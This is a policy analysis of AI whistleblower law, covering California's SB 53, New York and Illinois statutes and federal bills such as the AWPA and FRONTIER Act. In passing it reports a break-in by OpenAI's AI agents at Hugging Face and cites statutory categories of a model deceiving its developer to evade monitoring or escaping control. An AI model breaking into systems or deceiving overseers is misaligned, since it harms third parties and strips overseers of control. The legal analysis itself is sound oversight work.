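# Which government body should receive protected AI safety whistleblower reports

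## Why the recipient of a whistleblower report matters

A whistleblower is someone who works or used to work in an organisation and reports wrongdoing or danger there. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for such reports under certain conditions, which in the United States vary by statute. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, no federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed separate statutes for railway workers, food-processing staff and other groups, and the states have added their own laws.

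AI companies are an unusual workplace for this patchwork because outsiders know so little about what happens in them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best practice guide for legislators, argues that employees can detect risks in AI systems far better than a regulator could. It cites research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Those figures are only loosely relevant to AI, because fraud is already illegal and agencies exist to pursue it, whereas an employee at an AI company may be worried about something that no statute forbids and no agency oversees.

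An insider report is information about a danger or violation from someone who works or has worked for an AI company. A retaliation complaint is that person's claim that the employer punished them for making the report. The two often go to different places. Under most of the federal statutes, a punished employee can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which polices workplace safety, or sue in federal court, but neither the agency nor the court has to address the original danger. Some AI laws also require the company itself to notify the government after a serious event, but such a company incident report does not by itself help an employee who speaks up.

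### Speaker, subject and recipient

A report is a protected disclosure when the employer may not lawfully punish the person who made it. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. A law may cover employees but not contractors, or crimes but not hazards. It may also name designated recipients, the people or bodies to whom a report can safely go, so an employee could be protected for sending a memo to one recipient but lawfully fired for sending the same memo to another. A report that fails any of these conditions may have no protection. Courts in many states bar dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether that doctrine will apply.

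Suppose a safety tester at an AI company finds that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway and breaks no law by doing so.

LawAI uses a very similar example to show the main gap in California Labor Code section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute in the state where most leading AI developers have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 is strong in most respects. It covers public and private employees, protects reports made inside the company as well as to a government agency, and bars employers from adopting policies to stop whistleblowing. But the report has to concern a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The tester is an employee and could report to any agency in California, but the report would not be protected because the danger it describes is lawful. A lawyer advising the tester would probably look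 for a violation to attach to the report, such as a misleading statement to investors. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fills part of the gap for some employees and some very large risks.

Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York has a similar standard, which Ganz and Koch prefer to a list of violations. A tester in Chicago would therefore have stronger protection than California's section 1102.5 gives a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

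Besides losing the job, the tester risks a lawsuit or a criminal charge for wrongfully disclosing trade secrets. To convince anyone, the tester would have to hand over test results and perhaps details of how the model works. The company would call these trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Here too, a tester who chooses a proper recipient can still lack protection if the report is not about a suspected violation of law. A statute that protects only the tester's job would leave the company free to sue over the documents, so Ganz and Koch want protected disclosures to carry immunity from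 civil and criminal liability.

There are good reasons to limit who may receive such material. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring away an employee with access to them. Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. This is a serious worry in the tester's case, because the transcripts that prove the danger are also a partial guide to making a weapon. Since the transcripts should not be published, giving them to a government body that can hold them securely is close to the only way the tester can make the report.

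### How the question reached AI companies

The issue came to public notice in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to choose between giving up equity they had already earned and signing broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreements. These would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms, but the law that had allowed them did not change. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few employees will risk their savings on how a court might rule.

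An open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", followed in June 2024. Its 13 signatories, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

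OpenAI insiders also had their lawyers write to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements broke an SEC rule requiring secrecy agreements to leave people free to report securities violations to the agency. The choice of recipient determined what the complaint could be about. The SEC could enforce its rule on secrecy agreements but had no rule on dangerous models, so the insiders' main worry stayed out of the legal argument.

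In a second dispute at OpenAI, in October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an external AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

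The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two co-authors. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but he is right that OpenAI's public statements had offered little evidence either way by mid-October.

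An employee in such a dispute has a weak legal position, whoever is right about the facts. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government agency or to someone inside the company. METR is a private body, so an employee who gives it information outside the company's approved procedures has not used a protected route. Safety researchers also raise problems as a routine part of their work, and Ganz and Koch note that an employer may argue they were doing their jobs rather than whistleblowing. The guide recommends that legislators protect this "duty speech" explicitly.

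### How an established office handles a tip

The OpenAI insiders turned to the SEC, which has one of the most developed whistleblower programmes in the US government. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower reports on it every year.

The SEC accepts tips by post or through an online portal. Anyone who uses the portal gets a confirmation and a submission number, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. Tipsters can remain anonymous if a lawyer acts for them, and the law requires the agency to protect the identity of all whistleblowers. Enforcement staff assess every submission, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower*. The National Law Review's *What happens after I submit a tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office?* (2018) describes how staff sorted tips at the time. At least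 two SEC attorneys evaluated each tip for the Office of Market Intelligence. If a tip deserved deeper investigation, staff assigned it to one of eleven regional offices, a specialist unit or an enforcement group at headquarters. The people who read the tip therefore worked in the same agency as the people who could open a case and bring it to court.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Even the remaining 15,000 are a lot for staff who have to read each one. That year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. In the year to September 2026, the number of awards rose to 65 and their value to more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Dividing awards by tips would not give a success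 rate, because an award comes only after a case has ended, often years after the tip.

When a tip leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects from the wrongdoers. An office for AI dangers could copy the portal, the anonymity and the two readers, but it could not easily copy these awards, because if the company in the tester's case has broken no law, there is no sanction to fund one.

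### Four tests for a recipient

Ganz and Koch's guide covers much more than the choice of recipient, but it yields four tests for any office that might receive the tester's report. The office should be able to judge a technical claim, keep the source and the secrets confidential, act on what it learns, and answer by a deadline.

The guide recommends that any agency receiving AI reports should have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. The tester's report would be hard to assess because someone would have to decide whether the model's answers are correct, whether they go beyond what a textbook offers, and whether the safeguards on the released version would block them. Securities lawyers would not be qualified to make these judgments, which require a biologist and a machine learning specialist.

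**Confidentiality.** The guide calls for systems that protect the whistleblower's identity and the information, and for a way to report anonymously. Leaving a name off the form may not be enough in AI. If six people saw the results of a test, the company can guess from the report's contents who sent it, so the office also has to be careful about what it repeats when it questions the company.

Ganz and Koch consider an agency's power to act on disclosures as important as the protections themselves. In the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, all for violations of securities law (SEC, 2026). But if an AI model is dangerous without breaking any law, an employee who reports it may have no protection, and the agency that receives the report may have nothing to enforce. Legislators can protect the employee by widening what protected reports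 can cover and still leave the agency unable to act, so the model could stay on sale.

The guide takes its benchmark deadlines from the EU Whistleblowing Directive, under which the recipient acknowledges a report within 7 days and gives substantive feedback within 3 months. Ganz and Koch think the belief that nothing will happen is the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers, and that people tend to believe it when there are no fixed timelines. The SEC does poorly by this standard for such a mature programme. Its portal confirms receipt immediately, but the National Law Review advises tipsters not to expect updates after that. The EU deadlines govern when the recipient must reply, not when it must act on the danger, and three months is a long time if the model is already on the market.

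The two guides lean toward different answers on how many recipients a law should name. LawAI suggests that a formal government channel would ease companies' fears about trade secrets, especially if it were exclusive, so that only reports to that office were protected. Ganz and Koch want employees to be able to report to the attorney general, relevant state or federal agencies, law enforcement or members of Congress, much as the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would allow. An exclusive channel leaves fewer places from which secrets could leak. But if that one office lacks a biologist, or any power over a lawful product, the tester has no other protected place to report.

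## The attorney general and the emergency office in California

California sends insider reports and company incident reports to different offices. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company reports a serious event to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, but not one who reports it to Cal OES. The law took effect in January 2026.

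### The two routes

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident on the statutory list involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, a death or injury after a loss of control, or damage from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority,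 such as the police or a public safety agency, and the statute does not name Cal OES as the recipient.

The safety tester's company has released a model that helps with biological weapons, but nobody has been hurt yet. The release is therefore not a critical safety incident, and the company has no duty to report the danger to Cal OES. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this as one of the law's main limits. A large developer must still publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send Cal OES summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. But the company writes these summaries itself, and Ganz and Koch conclude in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that reporting a concrete danger from a released model falls to employees.

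A separate part of the law protects reports by covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its work creates a serious and specific danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

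A covered employee may take such a report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress, and it is unclear whether it includes a technical body without enforcement powers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also questions whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's is the more natural reading, because SB 53 requires the same official to send the state legislature an annual summary of these reports.

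An employee may still be protected for reporting to Cal OES, even though it is not on the list. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and Cal OES is one. SB 53 expressly preserves that right, including for employees SB 53 does not cover. It also adds violations that employees can report, because a company now breaks the law if it hides a critical safety incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large developer, ignores its own published safety framework. An engineer outside the safety team who reasonably believes that the company has concealed an incident can tell Cal OES and be protected by section 1102.5.

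### How Cal OES came into the bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a specialist state body, the Board of Frontier Models, but would still have directed employees' reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner.

The spring 2025 version of SB 53 already made the attorney general and federal authorities the outside recipients of whistleblower reports, though it had no system for company incident reports. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these AI systems without help from insiders. Committee staff meant this as a reason to protect whistleblowers, but it is also a reason to ask who in the attorney general's office would read the reports.

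By July, the bill would have sent company incident reports, as well as whistleblower reports, to the attorney general. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether the attorney general's office could respond quickly to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to an amendment under which companies would alert law enforcement first in urgent cases and still report to the attorney general within 15 days.

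Amendments dated 5 September made the change to Cal OES, according to a Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to update the bill's definitions by regulation and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Insider reports stayed with the attorney general.

Legislators gave no clear reason for the move. The July analysis had said that law enforcement could respond swiftly in ways the attorney general might not. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated that sentence but replaced the attorney general with Cal OES. Legislators may have chosen an emergency office for its speed, but the committee's staff were not convinced that it could respond as swiftly as law enforcement.

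In the transcript of the 11 September hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says that companies will send their internal risk assessments to Cal OES confidentially instead of publishing them. This explains the secrecy but not the choice of office. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. When the San Francisco Public Press later asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his staff did not explain who had made the changes or why.

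### After an insider report arrives

A covered employee can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. State law requires the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This works well for a complaint about unpaid wages, which a labor agency can receive, but it is less clear which authority should receive a report about a dangerous but lawful AI model.

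SB 53 lets the attorney general send insider reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The split between the offices limits where the tester can safely send the report, but the attorney general could still forward it to Cal OES.

During the initial review of a hotline call, officials must keep confidential the call's contents and the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI therefore overstates the problem for hotline calls when it criticises the outside channels for having no requirements on anonymity or confidentiality. But this duty covers only the initial review, and SB 53 adds little to it. Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the whistleblower's identity, although the law does protect it in the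 attorney general's annual summary. A careful official would remove identifying details anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report would have to trust the official to do so.

Insider reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the company can obtain one through a records request. The exemption also makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether the state acted on a report. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the insider reports the office has reviewed, and Cal OES must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both summaries go to the legislature and the governor, anonymised and aggregated. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public will not learn from the Cal OES summary which models were involved.

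The law sets no deadline for the attorney general to acknowledge or answer an insider report. It requires Cal OES to review incident reports from companies, but does not require the attorney general to review reports from employees. A large developer, by contrast, must run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

### Whether the offices are ready

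Cal OES has opened an online portal where companies and the public can report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Companies also use it to submit internal risk summaries. The page, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, gives no figures for reports received. The state's register of official reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first Cal OES summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none filed so far.

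The attorney general's hotline is older than SB 53 and was not designed for technical reports about AI. Ganz and Koch write that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. Cal OES has also gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, has since moved from Oxford to Cal OES. One AI specialist in each office would be a start, but assessing the tester's report would also require a biologist.

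The California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that Cal OES would have continuing costs of possibly the low millions of dollars a year, and that the attorney general's department would need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff to enforce the law. These were rough estimates from before the law passed, but they suggest that the larger technical staff may end up at Cal OES, to which employees cannot safely report a danger that breaks no law.

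Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it. In a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent from a leading AI company was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, so the result may not reflect the views of the whole industry.

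### The case for each office

The best argument for the attorney general is that only that office can sue a company for the civil penalties in SB 53, which reach $1 million per violation. A single penalty would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and would hardly hurt it, but a lawsuit also brings publicity and legal costs.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit shows that the state will take a leading developer to court over a safety failure. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to the tester's report, because the break-in had already happened and was public knowledge, so the state needed no confidential tip.

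LawAI objects that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 narrows that gap. Suppose the company's published risk summary says that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons, but the tester's results show that it does. The company may then have made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could sue unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If instead the company published the results accurately, followed its own framework and released the model anyway, the attorney general would have nothing in SB 53 to enforce.

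Cal OES would be better able to put the tester's report in context. It holds incident reports from all the frontier developers and internal risk summaries from the large ones, so its staff could check whether a warning fits a pattern or contradicts what the company has filed. It can also pass information to other state agencies that would have to prepare for an attack. But, as LawAI points out, it lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

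Ganz and Koch are more hopeful and argue that Cal OES could force companies to disclose more by setting detailed requirements for their risk assessments. The text of SB 53 gives this reading limited support. It requires Cal OES to create a way for companies to submit summaries, but lets each company propose its own reasonable schedule. The regulations that it expressly allows Cal OES to adopt are about which federal reporting rules can substitute for California's.

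LawAI calls the separation of channels "perhaps unusual" and urges the two offices to work closely together. Adding Cal OES to the list of protected recipients would be simpler. Security is the obvious objection, but employees' reports would add little to the secrets Cal OES has to guard, because the law already requires companies to send it their risk summaries. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that Cal OES would need serious safeguards to keep those summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries.

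Wiener has defended the whistleblower section in general terms, calling it a "very bold new step" because it covers dangers that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that federal aviation, car and railway laws had covered such dangers for years, and had protected contractors too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the outlet that the bill's backers had wanted to balance public protection against companies' fears for their trade secrets. This may explain why the section protects fewer people, but not why Cal OES is missing from the list.

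### The tester and the contractor

If the tester is an employee of a frontier developer, SB 53 probably gives good protection for a report to the attorney general. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities clearly counts as assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, and expert-level help with a biological weapon is on the list of catastrophic risks. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof that more than 50 people would die. The law protects covered employees who warn of a danger as well as those who report violations, so a San Francisco Public Press table that marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs is wrong about these employees.

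The company could still argue that the model's answers are no worse than what anyone can find in a library. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The tester's legal protection therefore depends partly on whether the answers go beyond a textbook, and the tester may have to judge that before speaking to anyone outside the company.

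Sending the same report to Cal OES would be risky. The tester could use the online portal, which is open to the public, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect the report unless it also described a suspected violation of law.

| Who reports what | To the attorney general | To Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee: a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected |
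| Other employee: a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected |
| Any employee: a suspected violation of law | Protected | Protected |
| Independent contractor: either kind of report | Not protected | Not protected |

*Protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.*

If the company retaliates, the tester can sue and ask for a court order while the case continues. The tester must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard probably deters companies more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

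A contractor with the same test results would be in a much worse position. The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk, and their employees, if they reported to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer. The September version removed this protection, and committee staff acknowledged in their analysis that this left external testers and auditors with none. Ganz and Koch add that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to forbid an outside evaluator from taking concerns to a regulator. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a person deciding whether to report a weapons risk should not have to depend on that.

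### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had its own whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law, which covers dangers as well as violations.

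That general law suits the tester better than SB 53 in some respects. It has no 50-death threshold, and LawAI notes that it covers contractors and applies to significant harm to even one person. An employee would not have to work in a safety role to be protected.

Ziosi notes that Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled partly on SB 53. The state's general whistleblower statute, like New York's, already covers reports of dangers that involve no legal violation. An engineer outside the safety team who learned of the tester's results would therefore have a stronger claim to protection in Chicago or New York than in San Francisco, even after SB 53.

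## Federal bills that list several recipients

SB 53 names only one state office to which an employee can safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), would protect an employee who made the same report to almost any agency or to Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

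### The AWPA's list

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employee may report to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the employee may report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Former employees and independent contractors have the same protection, so a contractor whom SB 53 leaves out could use any of these routes.

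The Attorney General in the bill is the head of the US Justice Department. The bill does not restrict "agency" to federal agencies, so a report to California's attorney general may well qualify too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to settle the point by adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list. Their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was published by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative and a partner think tank.

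The AWPA does not define "appropriate regulatory official", and Congress has not made any regulator responsible for the most advanced AI models. An employee who picks the wrong agency probably keeps the protection, because any regulatory agency counts, but the agency may do nothing with the report if nobody there understands it. The bill does not create an office or hotline for reports, or require any recipient to read, forward or answer them.

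The bill also covers a wide range of subjects. Employees could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category applies even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe, so the bill has no threshold comparable to SB 53's 50 deaths or injuries.

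Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. In their reading, the employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response by the company, which could cite almost any response as a defence. This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief on both points. But an employee could still have difficulty meeting that standard if they go to the government before the company has had time to react, which is when a warning is most useful.

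The tester from the running case would be fairly well protected. The company knew the results and released the model anyway, which is good evidence that it failed to respond. It would probably argue that it had added filters to block dangerous questions, and the tester would need a reasonable basis for thinking the filters were inadequate. An engineer outside the safety team would have the same protection. A researcher at an outside evaluation organisation might not, because the bill protects people from an employer that pays them. Gitau and colleagues note that some evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships.

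### The complaint about retaliation

If the tester reports to a Senate committee and the company fires them, their retaliation complaint goes to the Department of Labor, which would examine only whether the report contributed to the dismissal. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the tester has not caused the delay in bad faith, the tester can sue in federal district court and ask for a jury.

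A tester who wins gets the job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the tester into arbitration first. Filing the complaint ends any anonymity, because the department must notify everyone named in the complaint, including the employer.

Because an employee could otherwise wait six months without a salary, Gitau and colleagues want interim orders that would keep the employee in post while the case continues. SB 53 already allows such orders. They also want the bill to explicitly include equity in back pay, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. They cite self-reported figures that put equity at 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic.

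### The Attorney General and Congress

Among the outside recipients, the Justice Department has long experience of turning tips into court cases. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites an analysis of the department's fraud statistics in which whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil funds recovered from 1987 to 2023. But the Attorney General would have no obvious case against a company that lawfully released a dangerous model.

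A congressional committee can question executives, demand documents and propose a change in the law even if no one has broken an existing one. The tester's report describes a gap that legislation could close. Grassley argues that whistleblowers are among the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the AI industry. His office obtained the 2024 letter to the SEC about OpenAI's secrecy agreements.

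Secrecy is a bigger problem because the AWPA would protect a disclosure to any of the 535 voting members of Congress but sets no rules for how their offices store test results or whom they may tell. Most offices have small, generalist staffs, and few could judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. A committee that routinely handles classified material would be a safer choice for the tester than a local representative, though the bill treats the two alike. Neither could take the model off the market without new legislation.

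### The defence bill amendment and section 113

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as Senate Amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote than the AWPA had alone. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as extending protection to contractors, but the AWPA already covered them.

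The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, is a much larger proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 113 copies the AWPA's list of recipients almost word for word and sends retaliation complaints to the same department. The main difference is that employees may report less, because the draft limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law related to AI and drops the separate category for security lapses. Obernolte was also the House sponsor of the AWPA, so the drafters had its wider definition available.

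Section 113 may still protect reports of lawful dangers, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8). That provision of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

A company would reply that the provision protects only government staff, so a private employee's report cannot be a disclosure "under" it. The sponsors' description supports the company, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that section 113 protects people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers. The employee could best answer that section 113 is about private employers, so the cross-reference would do almost nothing if it applied only to government staff. Courts usually try to give every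 phrase in a statute some effect, so the employee's reading is probably the better one. If courts adopted it, section 113 would be simpler to use than the AWPA for reporting a danger to public safety, because the employee would not have to address the company's response. Congress could remove the doubt by restoring the AWPA's reference to dangers.

The tester may not need the cross-reference, because the draft would also create new federal duties that a company could violate. It counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the Commerce Department within 15 days. If the tester can show that the released model's safeguards fail and that the company has not reported it, the tester's report concerns a violation of federal law. Large developers would also have to follow their own published safety frameworks, which partly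 meets Luskin's proposal that employees should be able to report a company for ignoring its internal safety rules. The tester's case is harder if the company reports the failure, follows its framework and keeps selling the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It keeps the June draft's audits and company incident reports but has no whistleblower section. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same framework as the draft.

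The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set up a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents. Companies and any "member of the public" could use it, including an employee. The Under Secretary must review every report from a company but only "may" review one from the public. The bill would not protect an employee who used the channel. The tester's report would not qualify because the bill dropped failed safeguards from its list of incidents and nobody has yet been hurt.

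Unlike the AWPA, however, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later orders up to 90 days each. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground, so a report to the Justice Department or a senator would have to reach Commerce before it could stop a release. If Congress passed both bills, the tester could report with protection to the Under Secretary, whose department could act on the report.

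None of these proposals had become law in the latest available records. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on wtfvote.us, a bill-tracking site, shows the Senate version of the AWPA in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House version in the Committee on Education and Workforce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act in two House committees. The Congressional Record lists other amendments to the defence bill, including two from Grassley, that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table". Like Amendment 6115, they have no effect unless the Senate takes them up and adopts them.

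| Proposal | Protects insider reports | Covers dangers that break no law | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWPA (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Sent to committees, May 2025 |
| Senate Amendment 6115 | Yes | Probably, as a near copy of the AWPA | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Yes | Unclear | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
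| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No | No | Sent to committees, July 2026 |

*The records date from May to September 2026 and would not show later action.*

### One office or an open list

The AWPA and section 113 let the employee choose the recipient. LawAI thinks a federal law should also set up a formal process, such as a hotline or a designated office. This would give employees an obvious place to go and some assurance that their report would reach the people best equipped to deal with it. Some existing statutes, including those for railway and road transport workers, direct an agency to write rules for receiving safety reports. LawAI would prefer an agency with experience of handling sensitive AI information. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which at the time was responsible for collecting information from frontier developers.

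LawAI also offers the option of making that office the only channel, partly as a concession to companies worried about trade secrets. Congress could protect reports of dangers that break no law only when they go to one secure office, and the tester might prefer this to having no federal protection.

Protecting only reports made to one office would be a bad arrangement if that office did not work. An employee whose report sat unread for months could not take it to a senator without risking dismissal. The FRONTIER Act, which does not require officials to review reports from the public, shows that Congress could easily create such an office. The office's leaders might also be reluctant to act against a company that the government wants to succeed. And an employee who made an honest mistake and wrote to the wrong agency would lose protection.

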